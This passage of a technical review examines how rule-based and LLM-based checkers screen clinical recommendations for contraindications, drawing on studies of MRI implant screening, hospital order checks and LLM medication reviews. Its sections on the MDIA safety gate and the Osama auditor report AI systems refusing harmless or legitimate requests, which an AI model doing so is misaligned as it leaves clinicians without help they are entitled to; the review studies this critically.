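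Revising the keywords raised the positive predictive value from 27.9% in the quarter before the revision to 85.7% in the study's last quarter. Sensitivity fell from 92.6% to 90.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The sensitivity figures include only patients whose details passed through the software. Same-day appointments and paper-based requests bypassed it, so it evaluated only 238 of the 451 devices that patients had. It found 46% of all 451. Manual reviews and a final interview covered the rest, and the misses harmed nobody. The hospital still interviews every patient, in line with the American College of Radiology's manual on MRI safety.

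In the year after the study, the software missed 22 devices: 15 because of timing, six because of missing data and one because of a missing keyword. Request forms were also unreliable, because doctors had left 40.6% of the devices off them. A checker for LLM recommendations would likewise miss contraindications left off the request if it took its facts from there.

A search of free-text notes can find some implants that nobody coded. Ridley (2019) reported that a Harvard team searched radiology reports and clinical notes in two ways, one using terms chosen by experts and the other using terms from public medical vocabularies. Both methods accurately identified patients with high-risk devices. The Singapore software searches radiology reports but not unstructured clinical notes, and it can't confirm whether a surgeon has since removed a device.

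Once the software finds a device, it needs the device's MRI status. The FDA's AccessGUDID database lists devices as MR Safe, MR Conditional (safe under stated conditions) or MR Unsafe, based on manufacturers' reports. If the patient's record contains the exact model, a rule can look up its status.

LLMs are less reliable when they have to infer a device's status. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) gave five models the names and descriptions of 999 devices but withheld the status field. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had an AUROC of 0.854, which roughly means that, given one device from a category and one from outside it, the model ranked them correctly 85% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Some descriptions contained MRI information, which made the task easier. A model that is wrong this often could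 help staff decide which unidentified devices to investigate first, but it shouldn't be used to clear a patient for a scan.

### Contrast agents

Screening contrast agents involves separate checks for kidney function and past reactions. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* describes an LLM that answers questions using a library of contrast guidance. According to one entry, patients with an eGFR below 30 have a significantly higher risk of kidney injury from iodine-based contrast, the kind used for CT, and need preventive measures. A rule based on this entry would alert staff to take precautions but not block the scan.

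The example patient's eGFR of 28 would trigger this rule if her doctors replaced the MRI with a contrast CT. Doctors disagree about whether the warning should stop them. *Critical reflection on the indication for computed tomography* reports a survey of 363 doctors about contrast CT for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For a patient with an eGFR below 30 or a similarly poor creatinine result, 23.1% of the doctors saw no contraindication, but only 2 of the 32 radiologists agreed. Most of the doctors (58.7%) did not consider even end-stage kidney failure a contraindication. The only condition that participants commonly treated as an absolute contraindication was a previous severe reaction to contrast.

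The European Society of Urogenital Radiology's updated guidelines, *Hypersensitivity reactions to contrast media*, base precautions on the severity of a patient's past reaction. After a mild immediate reaction, staff should interview the patient, choose a different agent if they know which one caused the reaction and no specialist has advised otherwise, and observe the patient for at least 30 minutes. After a moderate one, they should refer the patient to a drug allergy specialist. The guidelines also say never to deny a patient a well-justified contrast scan when no alternative imaging is available.

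A rule that blocks contrast for anyone with a "contrast allergy" goes against the guidelines. A better rule would need the name of the agent, the severity of the reaction and how soon it began. Under the guidelines, staff should improve the allergy entry in the record, which would also help the next automated check.

Hallinan, Leow and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, tested a system that combines an LLM with fixed rules to decide whether to use contrast in an MRI scan. The LLM, Claude 3.5, extracted facts from the request and clinical notes, such as a suspected tumour, an infection or earlier surgery. A script then approved contrast if these facts included at least one reason to use it and no kidney failure or other contraindication. The system's decision matched that of two senior radiologists in 94.4% of 608 scans, compared with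 92.1% and 92.9% for two less experienced radiologists.

Those percentages mostly measure whether contrast was useful, so they provide little evidence about safety. Researchers had picked out the relevant notes by hand, which removed one of the hardest steps. The script also treated contrast as safe if the notes didn't mention kidney failure. Looking up the latest kidney test result would fix this with little extra work.

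### Radiation in pregnancy

A radiation rule needs to check both whether the patient is pregnant and which part of the body is being scanned. A CT of the pelvis exposes the fetus directly, whereas a CT of the head gives it very little radiation. A rule that flagged every CT in pregnancy would produce many unhelpful warnings and could delay a scan for a suspected stroke. The rule should exclude ultrasound and MRI because they don't use ionizing radiation, but MRI contrast needs a separate pregnancy check.

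Knowing who is pregnant is the hard part. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the list of diagnoses, which stops drug warnings from working. A radiation rule would fail for the same reason. A checker could prompt for pregnancy status whenever a patient of childbearing age has no recent answer on record, so it would not prompt for the 74-year-old.

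There is little evidence on automated screening. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging*, a 2025 review, mentions identifying pregnant patients before scans that use radiation as a possible future role for LLMs.

### Invasive tests and blood thinners

A simple rule would flag any invasive test, such as the CT myelography that might replace the example patient's MRI, if the medicine list includes an anticoagulant. But the list may not show whether the drug is still acting. Doctors usually stop warfarin about five days before a planned procedure. If someone removes it from the list on the first day, the rule will miss the conflict while the patient's blood is still slow to clot, but if it stays on the list, the rule will keep warning after the drug has worn off.

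For warfarin, the rule needs to check a recent INR as well as the medication list. INR doesn't reliably measure the effect of newer anticoagulants such as apixaban, so for those the rule needs the time of the last dose and the patient's kidney function, which affects how quickly the drug clears. Hospitals usually record the time of each dose for inpatients, but staff have to ask patients who take the drug at home when they last took it.

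The severity grade also depends on the procedure. Bleeding after drawing blood from the arm is easy to see and stop, but bleeding around the spinal cord can cause paralysis. A rule also can't determine whether stopping the anticoagulant is safe, because that depends on why the patient takes it. For urgent cases like this one, a warning that shows the drug, the latest INR and the reason for treatment would be more useful than a block.

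### How well do installed systems perform?

The best evidence on medicines comes from a simulation test that Leapfrog runs for US hospitals. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live record system, with their diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician then orders a set of drugs for them and notes every warning or block that appears. The score is the percentage of harmful orders that the system catches.

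*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explains that experts based almost all the test orders on real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes safe orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on them. The test doesn't cover scans or invasive tests.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when the systems still missed about a third of the harmful orders. Scores for basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. Scores for advanced checks, which mostly require the patient's age, diagnoses or laboratory results, rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so the change may partly reflect which hospitals took part. Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals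 that volunteer care more about safety than others do, in which case the true national figures were lower.

Co and colleagues then tested Medi-Span, a commercial database, with every warning switched on, and compared it with hospitals that had installed it. The table combines their results with those from 112 hospitals in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023).

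| Type of error | Medi-Span, everything on | Hospitals using Medi-Span, 2018 | 112 hospitals, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% | 88.2% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% | 87.7% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Laboratory result | Not tested | Left out | 52.4% |
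| Missing follow-up test | Not tested | Left out | 32.6% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| Age | 100% | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** | **67.3%** |

Hospitals did well on allergies and poorly on checks that depend on age or diagnosis. A rule that checks kidney function would catch the LLM's magnesium error from RxEval, but the hospitals in the table caught only about half of the errors that involved a laboratory result.

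Medi-Span scored 94% with everything turned on, but hospitals using it averaged 65.7%. Co and colleagues attribute the gap to how hospitals set up the software. Hospitals can raise the severity at which a warning appears, turn off warnings for whole classes of drugs, or choose which diagnosis codes trigger an alert. The supplier of the record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and database, scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89%.

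Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, so they have an interest in finding that the product works and that hospitals' settings are to blame. The 94% figure also does not measure false alarms.

Newer national figures are higher, though they measure different things. Co and colleagues put recent average scores at about 75%. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met its standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. According to the group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if it enters at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and gets alerts for at least 60% of common serious errors in the test, so it can pass while its software misses 40% of those errors.

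The share of hospitals that met the standard is easy to confuse with the average score. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* gives 65.6% as the share that met the standard in 2018, which is also the average score for that year. It would be wrong to conclude that hospital software now catches 90% of harmful orders.

Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study of only 1,000 admissions at five community hospitals, which found about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5-point rise in the score, a relative reduction of 43%. If each 5-point rise had the same effect everywhere, the national rise of 11.7 points by 2018 would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these injuries, which is hard to believe. Hospitals that set up their software carefully may also be careful in other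 ways, and five hospitals are too few to separate the effect of that care from the effect of the software.

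## How does an LLM check a recommendation, and how is it combined with rules?

An LLM can use information that a rule can't, such as a pacemaker mentioned in a letter but never coded in the patient's record. Developers use this ability in four designs, which they often combine. The evidence favours using the LLM to read the record and rules to make the decision wherever a written rule exists. However, most of the tests are small, and some took their correct answers from the system being tested.

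| Design | What the checker sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LLM verdict | The record and the recommendation | Drug facts that the LLM never learned or fails to apply |
| Retrieval | The same, plus passages from drug labels or guidelines | A fact in a passage that the search didn't return |
| Extraction for rules | Facts that the LLM took from the text, and written rules | Facts that the LLM overlooked, and risks that have no rule |
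| Revision loop | Each new version of the recommendation | Anything that the checker inside the loop misses |

### Asking an LLM for a verdict

In the simplest design, the software puts the patient's record and the recommendation into a prompt, and the LLM returns a verdict and a reason. Nobody has to write a rule for each drug, and the LLM can combine facts from different parts of the record. But the LLM relies on what it learned in training, and it may give different verdicts on the same check.

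General text covers contraindications poorly. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) examined Wikipedia's articles on 574 drugs and found that they named 20.3% of a sample of conditions the drugs treat, but only 9.8% of a matching sample of contraindications. It also tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. All of these models are small by current standards.

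Stronger models know many more contraindications but don't always apply them to the right patients. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on pairs of nearly identical cases. In a typical pair, a detail such as age or kidney function triggers a safety rule in one case but not in the other. On average, the models were right in 57.7% of cases where the rule applied and 37.1% of cases where it didn't. When the rule didn't apply, they often still gave the warning.

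One of the rules calls for a lower dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults with a creatinine clearance below 30. In the test case, a 73-year-old man had a clearance of 52, and the task was to pick which of several painkillers needed a lower dose. The response from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, mentioned his clearance and identified "none of the above" as correct, but its final answer was "tramadol", with a general concern about kidney impairment given as the reason. This pattern was common. Among the wrong answers to cases where the rule didn't apply, 85.6% mentioned the changed detail and 69.8% kept the original choice of drugs.

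The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no such bias. It was correct 74.6% of the time when the rule applied and 77.9% when it didn't, but it got both cases right in only 48.3% of pairs. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to include exactly the right options. Even so, a rule always compares 52 with 30 correctly, and in a checker each of these needless warnings would be a false alarm.

### Looking up the drug first

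An LLM checker can look the drug up instead of relying on what it learned in training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits drug labels or guidelines into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and often adds a keyword search. The software then adds the best matches to the prompt, and the LLM answers from them.

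Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval-augmented system using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and South Korea's official contraindication data (*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*). They tested it on 300 questions, such as whether a pregnant woman could take a particular tablet. The drug or pair of drugs was contraindicated in half of the questions.

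| Question about | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini alone | Accuracy with retrieval | Contraindications missed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| A child's age | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| Two drugs together | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives different accuracy figures, but its detailed counts match those in this table. Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini seems to have labeled almost every drug contraindicated, which would be right about half the time on this test.

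For each of the 21 missed pairs, the system retrieved no supporting entry and therefore classified the pair as safe. The entries were in its database, because Bang and colleagues had drawn the contraindicated examples from it. An ordinary lookup by drug code should have found all 21. Similarity search is poorly suited to a table of drug pairs and makes more sense for long prose documents.

Drug labels are long enough to need it. According to *FDARxBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs understand FDA labels, the average label has about 7,660 tokens (words or parts of words) and 46 passages. The "Contraindications" section alone is not enough, as with the example patient's two drugs. Rayeed and colleagues found that this section named 2.6% of the contraindications in their sample, while the whole label named 22.9%. The second figure is still low, partly because their reference database often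 lists a specific form of a disease where a label gives only the general one.

The benefit of retrieval depends on whether the source contains the answer. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models a passage from the drug's label instead of one from Wikipedia and research abstracts. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label listed the contraindication, but fell by 4.9 points when it didn't. A checker that finds no contraindication should therefore show the clinician which source it searched, rather than approve the drug.

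An LLM can also fail to use a passage that the search found. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) shows an exchange in which ChatGPT-5.3 searched the web and wrote that the painkiller rofecoxib had left the market, but still chose it as the answer. This is a single example, though it resembles the tramadol error.

Retrieval can cover the patient's history as well as the drug. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, by De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, describes HELIOT, which looks up a drug's leaflet while an LLM searches the clinical notes for past reactions and for related drugs that the patient has taken safely. If a patient reacted to one opioid but tolerated a similar one, the doctor may not need an interrupting alert. On 1,000 invented cases, HELIOT sorted reactions into seven categories almost without error. De Vito and colleagues estimate that it could halve interrupting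 alerts, but they have not yet tested it on real patients' notes.

### Letting rules decide

In the extraction design, the LLM turns text into fields, such as "drug: naproxen" and "creatinine clearance: 28", and ordinary code applies the rules to them. This lets anyone trace the verdict to a particular rule. Hallinan and colleagues' MRI contrast system uses this design.

A rule layer can also run after an LLM has given its own verdict, as in the system that Su (2025) describes in *MedRule-KG*. It judges pairs of drugs by three rules:

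1. A pair is unsafe if one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other.
2. A pair is unsafe if both drugs prolong the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat, because this can lead to a dangerous rhythm.
3. Any other pair is safe.

On 90 pairs, the LLM alone was right 76.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.0% when the prompt included the rules and the relevant facts about each drug, and to 100% when the rule layer corrected the answers. The 100% was guaranteed, because Su used the same three rules to write the answer key and the rule layer replaces any answer that breaks them. The LLM could have answered at random without changing that score. The 90.0% is more informative because it shows that the LLM misjudged one pair in ten even when given all the relevant facts and rules.

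The third rule would be dangerous in a hospital. Taking naproxen with warfarin is risky mainly because naproxen irritates the stomach and stops platelets from working properly, and the first two rules don't cover either effect. If an LLM correctly flagged this pair, the rule layer would change the verdict to "safe". A hybrid checker should let rules add warnings, but the lack of a matching rule shouldn't cancel a warning from the LLM.

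*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) provides better evidence for dividing the work. Its system looks for guidelines that contradict each other when a patient has several diseases. LLMs turn each recommendation into a logical statement, and a solver (a program that tests whether statements can all be true together) finds the conflicts. The system scored 0.861 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, while GPT-5 with retrieval scored 0.298. The system achieved this despite a 20% error rate in the LLMs' extraction step. The test compared guidelines with one another, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on patients' records.

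Rules have problems even when extraction goes well. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) points out that drug knowledge goes out of date, especially in fast-moving fields such as cancer treatment. It also notes that the implications of "renal failure" depend on whether it is sudden or long-standing and whether the patient is improving or worsening. If the LLM extracts only "renal failure: yes", a correct rule can still give the wrong verdict.

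### A hybrid checker tested on hospital prescriptions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, combine retrieval with fixed code in a system called PharmGraph-Auditor. It checks a prescription in four steps:

1. An LLM divides the work into small tasks, such as checking one drug's dose.
2. Fixed code writes a database query for each task. Numerical limits are in tables, while ingredients, drug classes and interactions are in a network of linked facts.
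3. When a query about limits returns several rules, a filter keeps the one that best fits the patient. If no rule matches a 65-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 25, for example, the filter looks for one about kidney impairment in general, and then falls back on the standard adult dose.
4. An LLM writes a report from the results, with the source text for each finding.

The report also lists missing patient information. If a drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease and the record has no kidney result, the system flags the missing result instead of guessing. Zhu and colleagues don't measure how often these flags were useful. A gap in the database could lead the filter in step 3 to apply the standard dose to a patient who needs less.

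The team tested the system on 100 inpatient records from one hospital and looked for five kinds of problem in each. The records contained 37 real problems. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages. F1 is 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value).

| Checker | Problems caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
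|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 of 37 | 9 | 70.3% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| The hospital's rules | 25 of 37 | 23 | 67.6% | 52.1% | 58.8% |
| A pharmacist working from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 | 45.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the hybrid's F1 as a 13.4% improvement over the hospital's rules, but the difference is 13.4 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms. Almost all of it comes from fewer false alarms, since the hybrid caught only one more problem than the rules did.

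The rules and the hybrid caught different problems, however. The rules found none of the risks specific to groups such as frail older patients or people with poor kidney function, while the hybrid found most of them. Zhu and colleagues explain that the information needed to spot these risks is often in notes and laboratory reports rather than coded fields. Because the two totals are nearly equal, the rules must have done better on other kinds of problem. A hospital that installed the hybrid would therefore have good reason to keep its old rules running too.

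The comparison is probably biased towards the hybrid, because the same pharmacist made the answer key by repeating the review with the help of the system's own database. A risk missing from the database could therefore be missing from the key as well. Many of the hybrid's false alarms involved drugs that seemed to have no purpose. For example, it flagged saline because the package insert doesn't list dissolving other drugs or flushing a line as a medical use.

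A second experiment compared three designs on the same cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 prescriptions with errors that contradicted the drugs' package inserts, and pharmacists reviewed a sample.

| Design | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 52.3% | 39.3% |
| LLM with the full package insert | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 95.0% | 79.2% |

The full system cost slightly less to run than giving the LLM the whole insert, because its prompts were shorter. Its sensitivity was 95.0% on these invented errors but only 70.3% on the hospital's records, so scores on invented cases may be little help in predicting performance on a ward.

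### Sending a recommendation back

A revision loop sends each rejected recommendation back to the generator until a version passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts. *CORE-Acu* (2026), which describes a system for planning acupuncture, defines the check mathematically. If *C* is the patient's conditions and *A* is the set of proposed treatments, the violations are

V(C, A) = {forbidden pairs within A} ∪ {forbidden pairs between C and A}

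and the plan is unsafe if this set contains anything. The first part matters for drugs too, because it covers conflicts between two new treatments, such as the effect of naproxen and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together on potassium.

The checker in the loop can also be an LLM. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026) uses two, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 4, and allows up to five rounds. They instruct the generator to remove unsafe instructions and avoid claims about diagnosis and treatment. A generator could comply by giving less advice, which would replace an error of commission with an error of omission. One precaution is to return only the part that failed to the generator. The system in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) does this with medication plans, so one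 bad drug doesn't force a rewrite of the rest of the plan.

Osama and colleagues built a system that checks an LLM's drug recommendations against regulators' warnings. The same LLM performs every step, with different instructions for each. It first chooses a drug, then extracts the names of the drug and the disease. Acting as an auditor, it then searches the web for bans and withdrawals. If it finds one, it returns the drug's name as forbidden and the system tries again. After three failed retries, the system makes no recommendation.

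The test used 103 multiple-choice questions in which the expected answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Five open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 90–99% of the questions on their own and 36–41% with the auditor. The improvement came mainly from refusals. None of the expected answers were safe, so the test can't measure how often the auditor would reject a good drug.

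Including boxed warnings also makes the results harder to interpret, because many commonly used drugs, such as warfarin, carry them. Some of the remaining "unsafe" answers may have been reasonable. Others may reflect technical faults, since 14% to 26% of calls to the system's components failed.

The auditor's biggest limitation is that it receives only the drug and the disease. Osama and colleagues designed it to find drugs that nobody should take. It would approve naproxen for the example patient because its input doesn't include her warfarin use or kidney function.

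### Deciding when the check should run

A check can do harm if it runs on the wrong kind of text. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions and writes documents for them. Before the system writes something a patient might act on, such as a discharge handout, a safety gate compares the drugs with the patient's condition. The gate uses a short table of dangerous combinations, including loperamide (a diarrhoea drug) with fever, naproxen-type painkillers with gut bleeding, and isotretinoin (an acne drug) with pregnancy. If the gate finds a match, the system refuses or adds a warning to the document.

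Cruz and Rey-Blanco measured the gate's effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with AI. Another LLM grades the responses. The gate raised the score by 2.2 points when it ran only on text that gave treatment instructions. When they applied it to every task, the score fell by 13.8 points because the system refused harmless requests that mentioned drugs, such as questions for teaching or help answering misinformation.

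The 13.8-point fall was measured on only 50 tasks, where scores vary by about 7 points through chance alone. Another change to the system gained 3.4 points on 50 tasks and then lost 2.5 on all 525. The 2.2-point gain is no larger than the normal variation on the full set. Still, the refusals could plausibly explain a large fall. A simple remedy is for the software to classify the text first and check it only if it contains a recommendation for a patient.

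These scores measure the overall quality of the answers, not how many contraindications the gate caught. The gate also has a short list of combinations, and none of those Cruz and Rey-Blanco give would make it block naproxen for a patient on warfarin.

### The example patient in a hybrid checker

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's warfarin and pacemaker are missing from the coded fields of her record and mentioned only in a letter. These are two of the data faults that make rules fail.

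In a hybrid checker, an LLM would first read the recommendation, the notes and the letter. It would list the three orders and add warfarin and the pacemaker to the known facts, quoting the source sentence for each so that a clinician can confirm it. The software would copy her creatinine clearance of 28 directly from the laboratory results, so the LLM couldn't misread it. It would then apply the rules to check every order against every fact and against the other orders.

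| Order | What the rules find | What the LLM adds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Interaction with warfarin; half dose needed; potassium risk with naproxen | Warfarin, from the letter | Return it with the reasons |
| Naproxen | Interaction with warfarin; creatinine clearance below 30 | Warfarin, from the letter | Return it with the reasons |
| Urgent MRI of the spine | A pacemaker with no MRI approval | The pacemaker's details, and the urgency of new leg weakness | Alert the radiologist and heart-rhythm specialist |

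The rule for the warfarin interaction applies whenever warfarin is among the facts, while an LLM might miss the interaction in a long record, as the models in RxEval missed allergies. But the rule works only if the LLM finds warfarin in the letter, so the checker should also prompt someone to ask the patient what she takes.

The letter also matters for the scan. At the Singapore hospital where Teo and colleagues tested their screening software, 56% of MRI incidents involved implants, and about two-thirds of those happened because nobody had disclosed the implant beforehand.

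Once the pacemaker is on the list, a rule can establish that it has no MRI approval, but the rule doesn't cover her new leg weakness. The LLM can link the weakness to the warfarin and point out that a bleed may be pressing on her spinal cord. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on MRI safety, recommends that staff document the risks, ways to manage them and the expected benefit of the scan. The LLM could draft that assessment within seconds. It could also remind staff to have the pacemaker checked and programmed before and after the scan, as *MRI Safety for Interventional Radiologists* advises. The radiologist and the heart-rhythm specialist would still decide whether to go ahead.

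The generator could still suggest nitrofurantoin and then ciprofloxacin and have both rejected, which would use up two of the three retries that Osama and colleagues allow. The checker can save retries by sending back the facts behind a rejection ("takes warfarin, creatinine clearance 28") along with the name of the rejected drug. If the retries run out, the case should go to a pharmacist, because the patient's infection still needs treatment.

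## How accurate are LLM checks of patients' medicines?

LLM checkers usually notice when something is wrong with a patient's medicines, but they are much less reliable at listing every problem and proposing a safe response. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on real patients in England. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but got both the problems and the remedy right for only 71 of them. Detection rates in other studies range from under half to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how each team defined a correct answer.

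### The NHS study

The patients came from a record system covering 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records held coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital visits, but no free-text clinical notes. The checker was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and it had no access to a drug database or guidelines. For each patient, it listed the problems it found, with evidence, and proposed a specific action if it classed one as necessary.

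Normand and colleagues chose 300 patients. A hundred had triggered at least one of ten written safety rules, such as one against naproxen-type painkillers in people with a stomach ulcer. Another hundred had triggered none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half of them. The team dropped 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. One experienced clinician graded the model's output for each patient at three levels, using the same record the model had seen.

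| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model flag a patient who needed a change? | Yes for 206 of 206 |
| 2 | If so, did it identify all the problems correctly? | Yes for 121 of 206 |
| 3 | If so, did it propose the right action? | Yes for 71 of 121 |

The clinician thought the other 71 patients needed no change, and the model agreed for 59 of them, a specificity of 83.1%. Among the patients who did have a problem, the model's output was correct at all three levels for another 71, or 34%. In total, 130 of the 277 outputs (46.9%) were fully correct.

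Most of the failures were partial. All 206 flags included at least one real problem. For 57 patients the model mixed real problems with mistaken ones, and for another 28 it listed only real problems but missed something. Only four of the proposed actions graded at level 3 were completely wrong.

The 100% sensitivity is less impressive than it sounds, because three-quarters of the patients had a problem and a checker that flagged everybody would also have scored 100%.

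### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, in 148 patients, by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withhold methotrexate, a drug that specialists manage, without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restart four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
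| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Urgently start insulin in a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, an angina drug, as if it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stop a woman's contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

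Factual errors made up 14% of the failures. The other 86% were contextual, meaning the model had the relevant medical knowledge but misjudged the patient or the situation.

The study rated only one failure as potentially severe. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and had recently started verapamil, which slows the heart but can make heart failure worse. The model correctly recognised the contraindication, but it recommended stopping verapamil immediately. The drug was probably controlling her heart rate, and stopping it without a replacement could let her heart race. The clinician wanted someone to find out why she was taking it and discuss safer alternatives with a specialist before changing anything.

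Normand and colleagues acknowledge that prompting for decisive answers may have contributed to the model's overconfidence. They instructed it to recommend definite actions rather than referrals or closer monitoring, and their example of a good recommendation was to stop verapamil immediately in a patient who also took a beta-blocker.

Better instructions would not fix every error, though. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her doctor had intended a daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The prompt had included a specific warning that doctors combine tablets in this way.

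A drug database would have prevented the Monomil error and probably most of the other factual errors, but it would have done little for the woman on verapamil. Free-text notes might have helped her by explaining the prescription. However, the clinician didn't have the notes either and still knew to ask about it.

A clinician also judged how much harm the faulty advice would have caused if someone had followed it without reviewing it. About 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The reviews covered long-term medicines, where there is often time to correct a mistake, so the same error rate could cause more harm in an emergency department.

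### How the model did on contraindications

The 46.9% figure covers a review of everything about a patient's medicines, including missing treatments, overdue tests and drugs with no clear purpose, so it is not an error rate for contraindication checks. The results for patients who had triggered a written rule come closer to measuring those checks, because several of the rules describe contraindications.

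Normand and colleagues found programming errors in two of the ten rules and analysed the other eight. The model flagged all 52 patients in whom the clinician confirmed the rule's warning. It named the specific problem in 43 of the 52 and proposed the right action in 40 (77%). That is far better than 34%, but the test was easier because the model had to find one known problem rather than all of them. The team had selected all 52 patients using simple rules, so ordinary software would catch the nine problems that the model failed to name.

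Rules erred too, by flagging patients who didn't need a change. The clinician agreed with the rules in about 70% of 73 cases.

| Rule | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Naproxen-type painkiller with a stomach ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Verapamil or diltiazem with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |

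The pattern is plausible, although the numbers are very small. The clinician always accepted the two rules closest to absolute contraindications but was more selective about interactions and monitoring, where the right response depends on the patient.

### Would the same check give the same answer twice?

Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. If the first run flagged a patient, 96.4% of later runs did too, but if the first run passed a patient, only 62.9% of later runs did the same. A patient who passed therefore had more than a one-in-three chance of being flagged on the next run, even though the record hadn't changed. The details varied even more, with an average gap of 0.55 between a patient's best and worst runs on a scale from 0 to 1.

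This instability also gave the team a way to test whether seeing the model's answer had influenced the clinician, an effect called anchoring. If the clinician's verdicts didn't depend on what the model wrote, a fresh run should agree with them about as often as the graded run did, because the graded run was just one of many possible runs. Based on the repeat rates, a fresh run would be expected to flag 198.6 of the 206 patients with a problem (206 × 0.964) and pass 44.7 of the 71 without one (71 × 0.629), for an accuracy of 87.8%. The graded run's accuracy was 95.7%.

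The gap of 7.9 percentage points suggests that the clinician tended to agree with whatever the model had written, at least in borderline cases. The gap may understate this effect, because the model had already flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem and would probably flag most of them again, which would lower the expected accuracy further.

Anchoring casts particular doubt on the 100% sensitivity. To record a miss, the clinician had to notice a problem that the model hadn't mentioned, and people overlook a lot when they work unaided. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the experienced pharmacist working from memory found fewer than half of the real problems. A second clinician who hadn't seen the output would have made the NHS result much more convincing, but Normand and colleagues explain that restricted data access made it hard to add one.

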